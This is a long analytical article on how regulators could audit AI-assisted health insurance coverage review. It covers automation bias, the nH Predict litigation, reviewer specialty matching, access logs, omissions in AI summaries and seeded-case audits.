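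Other differences from the experiments make automation bias seem more likely at an insurer. A reviewer may have to search hundreds of pages to find out that a proposal is wrong. Since patients appeal few denials, she rarely learns of her mistakes. She might also lose a bonus for disagreeing with the software, which a participant in an experiment would not. According to a summary by Stanford Health Policy, Mello and her colleagues worry that insurers' reviewers lack the time, expertise and incentives to check AI recommendations well.

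Licensed physicians seem to accept wrong suggestions often, including in their own specialty. The exact percentages don't carry over to insurance review, so using 20% or 45% as an insurer's catch rate in the formula would be a guess. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, right after a run of cases in which every suggestion was correct, and the pathology trial shows that the harm can be much lower with a different task and a better tool.

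Reviewers can also agree with wrong proposals without deferring to the software. Suppose an insurer's physicians have for years denied nursing-facility stays to anyone who could walk 50 feet, although the plan's rules have no such cut-off. A model trained on those decisions will propose the same denials, and the physicians will agree with nearly all of them because they would have denied the stays anyway. The override rate is then low because the software and the reviewers share a mistake. Hiding the proposals from the reviewers would not correct it, and comparing their decisions with the software's would show only that the model had learned to reproduce them. The clinicians who estimate w therefore need to apply the plan's written rules, and preferably should not come from the department that produced the training data.

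### The target at naviHealth

The experiments did not include pressure from an employer to agree with the software. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes such pressure from management at naviHealth, and credits the health news outlet STAT with the original reporting in November 2023. The company's nH Predict tool makes its predictions from a database of about six million patients. Internal documents showed that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

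A one percent margin on a predicted stay of 16.6 days is about four hours. Presumably naviHealth measured the target over many patients, since nobody could meet it every time. Even so, a coordinator who allowed one patient three extra days would have to cut three days from other patients' stays.

The 16.6-day figure comes from the records of a patient named Walter, which STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. Two days before the denial of payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate and asserted that Walter had recovered too well to meet Medicare's coverage criteria.

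*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, and that its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. The subcommittee said the company's denial rates increased each year while it was introducing automated processes, according to Axios (2024).

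The timing suggests that the tool had an effect but can't isolate it, because naviHealth took over much of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute review in July 2019, bringing new staff and procedures along with nH Predict. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how often anyone disagreed with the software. It does justify a closer look, and the subcommittee's staff recommended that CMS audit insurers after sharp increases in denials, according to AJMC.

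HEALTH CARE un-covered also cites federal investigators' figures on appeals over skilled-nursing stays. Plans reversed about 95% of the denials that patients appealed, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. These figures have the usual limits of overturn rates, and they are also too close to show much about naviHealth in particular.

### The company's reply

In its February 2026 court memorandum, UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. The company says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. If so, the override rate would be meaningless, because the physicians would have no proposal to override.

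In the same memorandum, the company acknowledges a less direct role for the tool, which coordinators use to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. Each time, the coordinator either authorizes a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who may deny it. The company adds that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule. But if a prediction leads a coordinator to review the woman with the new hip on day 14 instead of day 21, a physician may consider ending her coverage a week earlier, even if he never sees the prediction.

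Walter's records are also hard to reconcile with the claim that medical directors don't rely on the tool, though they don't quite contradict it. She had a different insurer, and a doctor can cite an estimate to support a conclusion he reached another way. The company's strongest wording, that medical directors have "never relied" on nH Predict, covers only prior authorization, and Walter was already in the nursing home.

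### Why a target makes agreement useless as evidence

A reviewer's agreement is evidence that a proposal is right only if she would probably have disagreed with a wrong one. Suppose 20% of proposals are wrong, and a careful reviewer who is free to disagree catches 90% of those and mistakenly overrides 1% of the correct ones. Only about 2.5% of the proposals she agrees with are wrong, compared with 20% of all proposals.

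Now suppose her employer penalizes disagreement, so she overrides 1% of proposals regardless of what the record contains. She agrees with 99% of the wrong proposals and 99% of the correct ones, so 20% of the proposals she agrees with are wrong, the same share as among all proposals. The insurer could truthfully report that a licensed physician agreed with the software in 99% of cases, even though her review added no information.

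A target like naviHealth's can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If coverage stops on the predicted day, many patients will go home then because they can't afford to stay, and the prediction will look right in the data. If the company later trains the tool on those stays, the tool will learn from departures that its own predictions helped cause.

An insurer has legitimate reasons to compare predicted stays with actual ones, since large gaps can expose a bad model or a nursing home that keeps patients too long. But holding staff accountable for the gap pressures them to match the prediction. If the target applied to coordinators but not to medical directors, the physicians' overrides could still be informative, although coordinators under that pressure would determine when the physicians saw each case. Before interpreting an override rate, a regulator should ask, for each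 stage of the review, whether anyone's pay, ranking or job depends on agreeing with the software.

### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, who alleged the 90% error rate in their complaint, may obtain that kind of information. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law preempts them, but he let them pursue claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining dispute is whether they did.

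In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group denies punishing staff who deviated from the tool's predictions.

Personnel records could help settle the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, requires UnitedHealth to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the post-acute care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. The order also covers the work of the company's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, but UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, rules or underlying data. The families may learn whether staff were free to disagree with nH Predict, but they will find it harder to test how often the tool was wrong.

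On September 1 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The doctrine generally stops plaintiffs from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. It matters here because one of the families' measures of damages is the amount members overpaid in premiums for a review they did not get, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

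The court has not yet certified a class, so the case still covers only the named plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the class certification motion and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because at the September hearing the judge gave the families more time for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose extensions of the other deadlines.

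The personnel records go back to November 2017, about 20 months before naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members. If the records show when managers began scoring staff on staying close to the prediction, the families' experts could compare decisions before and after that date. If extended stays fell sharply while the patients were similar and the version of the tool was the same, that would be much better evidence of pressure than any single year's rate of agreement.

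## Does it matter who reviewed the case and what they read?

Even a reviewer who is free to disagree with the software needs to know enough medicine to notice its errors and to read the part of the record that reveals them. Insurers can document the reviewer's specialty and the files she opened in every case, so both indicators are attractive to regulators. But like other process indicators, they are more useful for identifying an inadequate review than for confirming a good one.

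### How closely must the reviewer's field fit the case?

American rules on who may review a case differ a lot, sometimes within one statute. Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Utilization Review Agents*, any licensed physician may decide an ordinary appeal. But if the patient's provider requests a particular kind of specialist by the deadline, the reviewer must come from "the same or a similar specialty" as whoever would typically manage the condition. The strictest text is a model bill for state legislatures, the American Medical Association's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act* (2014), last updated in 2025.

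| Standard | Where it applies | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any licensed physician | Ordinary appeals in Texas | A license to practice medicine |
| "Appropriate expertise" | Denials in Medicaid managed care | Expertise in the patient's needs, with no field named |
| "Clinical peer" | Medical-necessity denials in Illinois | Whatever the state's definition of a peer requires |
| Same or similar specialty | Texas appeals where the provider asks for it | The field that typically manages the condition |
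| Same specialty plus experience | First denials under the AMA's model bill | That field, and a history of treating the condition |

"Appropriate expertise" can fit any case, but that flexibility makes it hard to enforce because a regulator has to argue about one reviewer and one patient at a time. "Similar" is also open to argument, and the Texas chapter's list of definitions does not include it.

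The rules also differ on whose specialty the reviewer should share. Before a Texas insurer denies care, it must offer the physician who ordered it a conversation with someone in the same or a similar specialty. On appeal, the reviewer's specialty is instead compared with that of whoever typically manages the condition. Suppose a Texas surgeon asks a commercial plan to cover a nursing-facility stay after a hip replacement. The first rule calls for another surgeon, but a rehabilitation physician or geriatrician probably knows more about the question in dispute, which is whether the patient needs skilled therapy every day.

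Texas doesn't require the specialist in this conversation to be the person who decides the case, but under the AMA's bill the treating physician must be able to speak to the physician responsible for the decision. The AMA's rule seems better, because a conversation with someone else may not change the reviewer's mind.

### Calculating a match rate

A regulator could measure specialty match as the share of denials in which the reviewer's field is one that the case calls for. This requires a list of reviewers' fields and a list of the fields that each case calls for. Clinicians who bill for care have a National Provider Identifier, and its public registry shows one or more taxonomy codes for each clinician, such as "orthopedic surgery". Clinicians choose these codes themselves when they register, so an auditor should compare them with board certifications, which physicians earn by examination.

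The second list gives the suitable fields for each service. Somebody has to write it, and the result can depend largely on how broadly they define "suitable". Suppose an insurer denies 100 spinal operations.

| Reviewer's field | Denials | Match on a broad list? | Match on a narrow list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General orthopedic surgery | 60 | Yes | No |
| Orthopedic surgery of the spine | 15 | Yes | Yes |
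| Neurosurgery | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Internal or family medicine | 20 | No | No |
| **Match rate** | | **80%** | **20%** |

Suppose one of the 100 requests was for a long and risky operation to remove a tumor from the spine, and the reviewer was an orthopedist who has spent 20 years replacing knees. He counts as a match under the broad list, but he may never have seen the operation and may be little better than an internist at judging whether a smaller one would be enough. The narrow list excludes him but would include a spine surgeon who treats only slipped discs.

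The AMA's experience requirement addresses this problem, but neither taxonomy codes nor board certifications record which conditions a physician has treated. Billing data would be a better source, because an insurer could check whether the reviewer has billed for that operation, or for treating that condition, in the past few years.

An overall match rate can also be high when the cases where specialty matters most are mismatched. If 990 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are routine and go to suitable reviewers, the rate is 99% even if all ten of the rare, complicated cases go to physicians in the wrong specialty. A regulator would learn more from the match rate for a short list of difficult services.

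Outsiders can seldom calculate any of these rates. Texas requires the letter rejecting an appeal to give the reviewer's specialty, but does not list it among the required contents of a first denial letter. The AMA's bill would require both letters to give the reviewer's identifier, board certifications and areas of expertise, and a bill in the New York State Assembly would add the reviewer's taxonomy code in a signed statement.

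### Would a specialist decide differently?

The experiments on automation bias offer only indirect evidence on whether a reviewer's specialty matters. In Dratsch's mammogram study, more experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong advice, which suggests that knowing the field would help a reviewer too. But all the participants were radiologists, so the study didn't compare specialists with generalists.

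The benefit of using a specialist probably depends on the case. A generalist can read a normal vision test as well as an eye surgeon can, but might not know that a spinal tumor is likely to come back if the surgeon leaves part of it behind. It's also unclear whether specialists would approve more requests or fewer. A spine surgeon may know that an operation rarely helps patients like this one, or may overrate the operations his own field performs. Giving the same requests to both groups would show whether they decide differently, but someone would still have to establish which decisions were right under the plan's rules.

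Insurers have practical reasons to resist strict matching, starting with the supply of specialists. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, the reviews would take about 680,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 340 physicians. The true figure would be higher, because specialists would also have to review the proposed denials they rejected. That would be expensive, but not obviously impossible for an industry that already pays physicians to do these reviews. Matching is harder in rare fields. Few surgeons remove spinal tumors, and those who do may know the surgeon who made the request.

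Matching the reviewer's specialty to the case can also delay a decision. Texas allows 15 working days for a specialty review on appeal. But for urgent appeals, such as those over continued hospital care, the same statute requires a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty to decide within one working day of receiving the necessary information. The AMA's bill would give insurers 48 hours for ordinary first decisions and 24 hours for urgent ones, also counted from when they have the necessary information. Because the bill also has a strict specialty rule, these deadlines could be very hard to meet for a rare disease.

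Physicians reply, fairly convincingly, that only denials need a specialist. An insurer that can't find a tumor surgeon in time can approve the operation. It would then pay for some care that its rules don't cover, and premiums would rise a little, but the patient would not lose treatment because of the insurer's staffing. Software can also reduce the cost of matching reviewers to cases. States and plans told MACPAC that they use automation to route requests to people with the right expertise, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacist.

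Texas provides a specialist on request, which is a reasonable compromise because the treating provider usually knows when the reviewer's field matters. But it does so only after someone appeals, and most denials are never appealed.

### What an access log can show

An access log is a record of what each user does in a computer system. Under 45 CFR 164.312(b), part of the federal security rules for health data, health plans already need some way to record activity in systems that hold patients' electronic information. The rule does not say how detailed that record must be, which matters a great deal here. A detailed log for the woman with the new hip might look like this:

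| Time | Reviewer's action |
|---|---|
| 9:00:04 | Opens the case, which displays an AI-written summary |
| 9:00:31 | Opens the surgeon's letter at page 1 of 2 |
| 9:00:52 | Opens the hospital record at page 1 of 140 |
| 9:00:58 | Closes the hospital record |
| 9:01:10 | Signs the denial |

The reviewer saw one page of the surgeon's letter and one page of the hospital record. If the therapy notes are on pages 88 to 93, she did not see them, and she lacked the information she needed unless the summary included what mattered in them. A log of only the documents she opened would list both documents, and her review would look complete. Hospitals often send a long record as a single file, so a log without page numbers may be nearly useless.

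A gap in the log can have an innocent explanation. She may have printed the therapy notes, or a nurse may have read them to her over the phone. Some tools display passages from the record beside the summary, so a reviewer can read the key sentence without opening the page it came from. The log should therefore record what the software displayed as well as what she clicked, and keep the version of the summary she saw.

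No log can show whether a reviewer was paying attention. A reviewer who scrolls inattentively through all 140 pages of a file produces a log that looks more thorough than that of one who goes straight to page 88 and reads it carefully.

Logs could also help an auditor identify which pages matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Jiang and colleagues that used hospitals' logs this way, treating the notes clinicians opened before writing their own as worth reading. An insurance auditor could find the documents that reviewers usually open before they override a proposed nursing-facility denial, then look for denials in which the reviewer opened none of them. This would not work if the whole department had stopped reading therapy notes, because those notes would then appear unimportant in the logs.

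### What AI summaries leave out

If the log shows that a reviewer read only the summary, her decision can be no better informed than the summary was. Recent studies suggest that AI summaries omit facts more often than they invent them. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians examined 147 AI-generated chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations (statements the record did not support). They also cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, in which 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

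Lin and colleagues built a tool that flags important sentences in a patient's notes that an AI-written summary leaves out. They trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences a clinician would include in a summary, then tested it on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two board-certified clinicians checked up to ten flagged sentences per summary and confirmed that an average of 5.6 were meaningful omissions.

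That is about 18 times the rate in Kahl's evaluation, and much of the gap may come from the method. Kahl's clinicians found problems themselves, whereas Lin's judged a list of possible omissions, each with an AI-written note on its context, and an omission counted if either clinician confirmed it. The higher figure may therefore be too high. But it also suggests that people who read a summary without such a list, as insurance reviewers do, miss much of what the summary leaves out.

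*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Two clinicians compared 104 AI summaries with the records and judged 97 accurate. The summaries did less well on rare diseases and on events spread over a long period, which may be the cases where a coverage reviewer most needs help. A summary can also be accurate but incomplete, for example if it says the woman with the new hip walked 50 feet on her third day but leaves out her two falls at night.

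All of these summaries were for clinicians treating patients. A coverage reviewer needs facts that a good hospital summary might omit, such as whether the patient can manage stairs and who is at home. An insurer could design its summaries around its coverage criteria, which might make them more complete for reviewers. The insurer would then need to search as hard for evidence that the patient meets the criteria as for evidence that she doesn't.

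Suppose 100 proposed denials are wrong, and for 30 of them the summary omits the fact that shows the error. A reviewer who reads only summaries has no basis for catching those 30, so we can't expect her to catch more than 70% of the wrong denials, whatever her specialty.

Having a second AI model check the summaries may not solve this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except for one planted error. They measured how often a checker rated the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

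Checkers did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods found only 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The lead author works at the company Composo, but the team has released the test cases and results, so others can check them.

Reading the original record is safer than reading a summary, but the original may now contain AI errors too. In a companion study, the same team examined 565 notes written by three commercial "AI scribes", which draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. If a scribe leaves a patient's falls out of the doctor's note, a reviewer could read the whole note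 and not learn of them.

### What the written reasons can show

The reasons for a denial should show whether the reviewer considered this patient. "The patient does not meet criteria for skilled care" could appear in any denial of skilled care. "The patient walked 50 feet on her third day and needs therapy twice a week" can be checked against her record and would be false of most other patients. A better rationale would also address the strongest evidence against the denial, in this case her falls.

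An auditor can look for stock reasons by removing names, dates and text quoted from the plan's criteria from each letter, then measuring how much of the remaining text is the same from one patient to the next. She removes the criteria because two patients who fail the same test should get the same description of it. If 450 of 500 letters are still identical, the reviewers recorded nothing in those 450 that distinguished one patient from another.

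The denial letter may be the wrong document to examine, because it can lawfully omit the reasoning. For denials based on medical necessity, the Labor Department's rules for employer plans require either an explanation that applies the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances or a statement that the plan will provide one free on request. An auditor should request the explanation and check whether it existed before the request.

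### The UMR case

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) accuses UMR, a claims administrator and subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, of denying claims in bulk. UMR served at least 2,136 self-insured employer plans when the department sued in July 2023.

The first concerned emergency room visits. For about 371 plans, UMR compared the diagnosis codes on each claim with a list. If none of the codes was on it, UMR allegedly denied the claim without considering anything else. But the plans promised to apply a "prudent layperson" standard, which depends on whether someone with average medical knowledge would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. A man with severe chest pain that turns out to be heartburn could easily meet that standard, but the code for his final diagnosis would record only the heartburn.

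The second concerned urine drug screening, which the plans covered when it was medically necessary. The department alleged that UMR denied every such claim from August 2015 to August 2018. UMR then began allowing claims from emergency rooms and urgent care centers, after finding that 98% of the emergency room claims were "overturned upon appeal". It allegedly kept denying all the others.

Until October 2019, UMR explained these denials to patients with a stock code that said the charges were "not considered medically necessary" and referred them to the benefit booklet. UMR then switched to a code saying that it had asked the provider for more information. According to the complaint, it kept denying the claims after the change. A regulator sorting UMR's denials by stated reason would have seen a large group of medical-necessity denials become denials for missing information, although UMR had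 allegedly not assessed medical necessity in either period.

If the allegations are right, these denials had no reviewer, so a match rate based on denials with a named reviewer would have left them out. An access log would have shown that nobody opened a record. The identical wording was the only sign that reached patients, but each patient saw only her own letter, so a regulator has to collect letters in bulk to notice the pattern.

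UMR (2023) moved to dismiss part of the case, arguing that ERISA did not allow the department to make UMR decide old claims again. The two sides settled before trial, and Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reported the court's approval in March 2025. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025) requires payments of at least $20.25 million. Patients get $68.85 for each drug-screening claim, and up to $103.27 more if they can prove they paid it. UMR must also reprocess emergency room claims for its current clients.

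According to the order, UMR no longer uses either practice. The order is not an admission of wrongdoing, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations were true. Most of the money comes from the employers' plans, because the order has UMR charge the payments to its clients. This is somewhat logical, since the plans would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them. UMR pays the administrative costs and a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-screening payments, which gives other administrators a fairly weak financial reason to review such claims properly.

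### When software drafts the letter

Comparing letters would easily have exposed UMR's stock wording, but an insurer that drafts its letters with a language model would pass the same test. The model can mention the patient's age, her operation and the 50 feet she walked, and can word the next patient's letter differently. These details may help patients by giving them a clearer idea of what to dispute, but they show only that the software processed the file. A reviewer who signs without reading will produce letters as detailed as a careful colleague's.

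If the insurer keeps both the software's draft and the final letter, comparing them gives some evidence of whether the reviewer checked the draft. A reviewer who changes nothing in 1,000 drafts may be receiving excellent drafts or may not be reading them. Checking a sample of letters against the record can help show which. If the letters contain mistakes that anyone who had read the record would have noticed, such as a physical examination during a telephone visit, the reviewer probably didn't check them.

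The letter also makes the access log more useful by identifying pages that supposedly mattered. If a letter relies on a fact from a therapy note written on the patient's third day, and the log shows that the reviewer never opened that note, she most likely took the fact from the software.

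## How could an audit test whether reviewers catch wrong denials?

An unopened therapy note suggests a poor review, but a complete log and a detailed letter don't show that the reviewer would have stopped a wrong denial. To test that, an auditor needs either cases with a known right answer or some control over what the reviewer sees.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it measures | Use in coverage review |
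|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Has specialists decide past cases again without seeing the first decision | Share of denials that were wrongful | Federal and state auditors re-review denials, but the main federal study was not blind |
| Seeded cases | Places test cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work | Catch rate | Insurers give reviewers hypothetical cases, but as an open test |
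| Hidden proposals | Withholds the software's proposal from a random half of reviews | How far the proposal sways decisions | Apparently none published |

### Deciding past cases again

For a blind re-review, the auditor lists every medical-necessity denial that a plan issued over, say, six months, including those nobody appealed. She draws a random sample and gets each patient's full record from the hospital or doctor, because the plan's copy may be missing relevant pages. She then removes the decision, the reviewer's reasons and anything the software wrote. Two specialists in the right field separately decide each request under the plan's written rules. If they disagree, an adjudicator settles the case without knowing who took which side.

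To keep the review blind, the auditor has to mix approved requests in with the denials. If every file is a denial, the specialists will soon realize it, even with the decisions removed. Including approvals adds work, but it also shows how often the plan approves care that its rules don't cover.

The number of denials needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected share p and a margin of error m, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

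n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If about 13% of denials are wrongful, an audit would need to sample 483 denials to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points, 174 to estimate it to within 5, and about 4,350 to estimate it to within 1. Each plan needs its own sample, so comparing ten plans, with each plan's share estimated to within 3 points, would take 4,830 denials.

If each specialist spends half an hour on a case and the two disagree on one case in five, reviewing the 483 denials would take about 530 hours, including the adjudicator's time. Reviewing an equal number of approved requests as well would double that. The total would take one physician roughly half a year, which is a modest amount of work for checking a large plan.

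Because the auditor reviews past denials, the audit delays nobody's care. But some patients who were wrongly denied will still need the treatment, so the auditor should send their cases back to the plan at once rather than wait for the final report.

To estimate the catch rate, the auditor also has to sample the proposals that reviewers overrode. Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, and reviewers issue 9,000 and override 1,000. If the specialists find that 13% of the issued denials and 60% of the overridden proposals were wrong, then about 1,170 wrong proposals got through and reviewers stopped 600, a catch rate of 34%.

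### The inspector general's 2022 study

The best model for such an audit is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. The office asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers to list every denial from the first week of June 2019. It randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials, of which 247 were eligible. To reduce the burden on the insurers with the most denials, it selected relatively few of their cases and gave each one more weight. Each case from the two largest insurers represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for each case from the nine smallest.

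Experts in medical coding checked each denial against Medicare's coverage rules. If the case depended on medical need, a physician chosen for her specialty read the records. If she thought the care unnecessary, the denial stood. If she thought it necessary, or wanted advice, a panel of three physicians discussed the case by phone, and the care counted as necessary only if they reached consensus. A coding expert then checked whether the request met Medicare's other rules.

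The office estimated that 13.3% of the denials (95% interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,630 in one week, were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, mostly after an appeal. In the sample, they reversed every such denial that someone appealed.

The method probably made the estimate too low. If a physician wrongly agreed with a denial, usually no second physician reviewed the case, but a physician who wrongly disagreed had to convince a panel. The case files also included the insurer's explanation for each denial, which may have swayed the physicians toward the same conclusion. The insurers supplied the records, so the office could not rule out that some were missing.

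It is less clear how many of these errors a better reviewer would have caught. Three cases from the study show the difficulty.

| Request | Insurer's reason for denial | What the office's reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| A walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome | She or he had received a cane within the past five years | Medicare's rule has no such limit, and the patient could not walk safely with a cane |
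| Botox for incontinence | The file lacked information on earlier use | The records of earlier use were already in the file |
| A nursing-facility stay for a 63-year-old with a complex history, including a stroke | The patient might not manage one to two hours of therapy a day | The patient needed daily skilled nursing and could have tolerated therapy |

The Botox denial looks like a reading error, which a careful reviewer would have avoided. In the walker case, the reviewer may have read everything and correctly applied the insurer's own criterion, which was stricter than Medicare's. The office could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of these stricter criteria, because the guidance at the time was too vague. An audit of reviewers should therefore record the cause of each wrongful denial. More careful review won't prevent denials caused by a bad criterion, so the insurer has to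 change the criterion. CMS audits criteria separately by selecting up to 20 services and checking whether the insurer's criteria for them improperly restrict care that traditional Medicare covers.

The study did not separate out denials that software had proposed. Its 13% figure covers all prior authorization denials at 15 insurers in 2019, so using it as the error rate of an AI tool would be a mistake.

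### When the experts disagree

Re-review assumes that specialists can say which denials were wrong. Often they can't agree. Suppose two of them separately judge the same 100 denials.

| | Second specialist: wrongful | Second specialist: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **First specialist: wrongful** | 6 | 7 |
| **First specialist: correct** | 7 | 80 |

They agree on 86 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them called only 13 denials wrongful, and two people who picked 13 files at random would agree about 77.4% of the time, mostly on denials that both left alone. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

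kappa = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.38 is rather poor. But kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, even if the specialists are good at their work. An auditor should publish the whole table, since readers can't reconstruct it from either figure alone.

The audit's result depends on how the auditor resolves disagreements between the two specialists. The rate of wrongful denials is 6% if both specialists must judge a denial wrongful, and 20% if one is enough. Using an adjudicator will produce a figure in between, but close cases will still be close after a third opinion.

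Blaming the first reviewer for the 14 split cases would be unfair, because a competent physician could have decided them either way. The six that both specialists rejected are much stronger evidence of a failure. The auditor could report both figures but judge reviewers only on the clear errors. She should also check why the specialists split. If they read "needs skilled therapy every day" differently, the plan's rule is too vague, and its reviewers are probably applying it inconsistently too.

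The inspector general's panels had to reach consensus by talking, which risks letting the most confident physician decide. If specialists write down their decisions before any discussion, auditors can avoid this and use the written decisions to calculate kappa.

### Planting cases with known answers

To make a seeded case, the auditor starts with a real, closed case in which several specialists independently agreed that the plan's rules support the care. She changes the name, dates and other identifying details, attaches a proposed denial with plausible reasons, and puts the case in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer decides it like any other case. The system stops the case before a letter goes out, and the auditor records whether the reviewer caught the error.

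If a group of reviewers catches 45 of 60 wrong denials, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. The interval would be somewhat wider if a few reviewers each handled many of the cases, because one careless reviewer could then account for several misses. Results for an individual are much less useful, because a physician who catches 7 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

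The auditor also needs seeded cases in which the proposal to deny is correct, to identify reviewers who reject every proposed denial. If reviewers reject 3 of 60 correct proposals, the false-override rate is 5%.

Airports have used a similar method for years. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and afterwards displays a message to the screener that the threat was fictional. This lets the employer measure how often screeners detect objects that passengers rarely carry.

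Research on visual search suggests that the number of planted cases affects how often reviewers miss them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in newly trained US airport screeners, who also did better after a period when threats were common and they got feedback on every answer.

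Reading a chart is different from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if it applies at all, an auditor who plants too many errors will make reviewers more alert and overstate their usual catch rate. Keeping planted errors to 1% of cases would mean spreading 60 of them over 6,000 cases. Ten reviewers who each decide 30 cases a day would finish those in about a month. In ordinary work, reviewers may stop looking for errors if the software is accurate, because its errors are rare.

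Reviewing 120 seeded cases at 15 minutes each takes only 30 hours. Preparing them takes longer, since each needs a realistic record and a right answer that specialists agree on. Some reviewers will also phone the surgeon about a case, so the auditor needs someone ready to answer as the surgeon's office.

A fictional case cannot cause a patient to lose care, but it could delay a real urgent request behind it in the queue. The auditor should keep test cases out of the urgent queue or add staff time to handle them. The health plan must also exclude the cases from its published figures and the data it uses to train its software. Reviewers deserve to know that some of their cases will be tests, but not which ones.

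The test's greatest weakness is that the auditor chooses the errors. The catch rate will look high if she plants obvious ones, such as another patient's X-ray in the file, and low if she hides a single decisive sentence on page 88 of 140. Because she needs cases with an agreed answer, the test also leaves out close calls. The best source of seeded cases is probably a blind re-review of the same plan's proposals, which supplies errors the software made, in roughly the proportions it makes them. She should also report results separately for misapplied rules and for facts missing from the summary.

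### The consistency tests insurers already run

Many insurers already give their reviewers test cases. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans, requires them to assess how consistently different reviewers apply the same criteria (inter-rater reliability), according to the magazine Managed Care. To meet this requirement, Humana's *Utilization Management Inter Rater Reliability* sets out a test on hypothetical cases, at least once a year, for every physician and other licensed employee involved in utilization review. Blue Shield Promise's *Inter-Rater Reliability Process* (2024) describes a similar annual test. MedStar Family Choice, a Maryland plan, cites both NCQA's 2026 standards and the state's external quality review in its *Inter-Rater Reliability/UM Decision Making* (2026).

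Other plans use real files. MCHP's *Interrater Reliability* calls for a coordinator to pick eight files at random for each reviewer and sets 90% as the threshold for further checks. With so few files, a reviewer who decides 30% of cases wrongly would still get all eight right about 6% of the time. Anthem adds monthly quality audits of its Medicaid physician reviewers to the annual test.

URAC, another accreditor, focuses more on who conducts each stage of the review. Its *Health Utilization Management Accreditation v8.0* (2021) lists an element on monitoring utilization review, and *Health Utilization Management Accreditation v8.1* (2022) has elements on automated-only review, AI software and review by a clinical peer. In a readiness sheet, URAC (2022) tells insurers to confirm reviewers' credentials and to pull random appeal files to show that the same clinician did not handle both stages.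 These safeguards are sensible, but a plan could satisfy them without knowing how many wrong proposals its reviewers catch.

NCQA's requirement comes closer to testing whether reviewers catch wrong denials, but reviewers who all apply the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly. Checking their decisions against an answer key based on the plan's written rules would expose the mistake, as long as the person who wrote the key doesn't share it.

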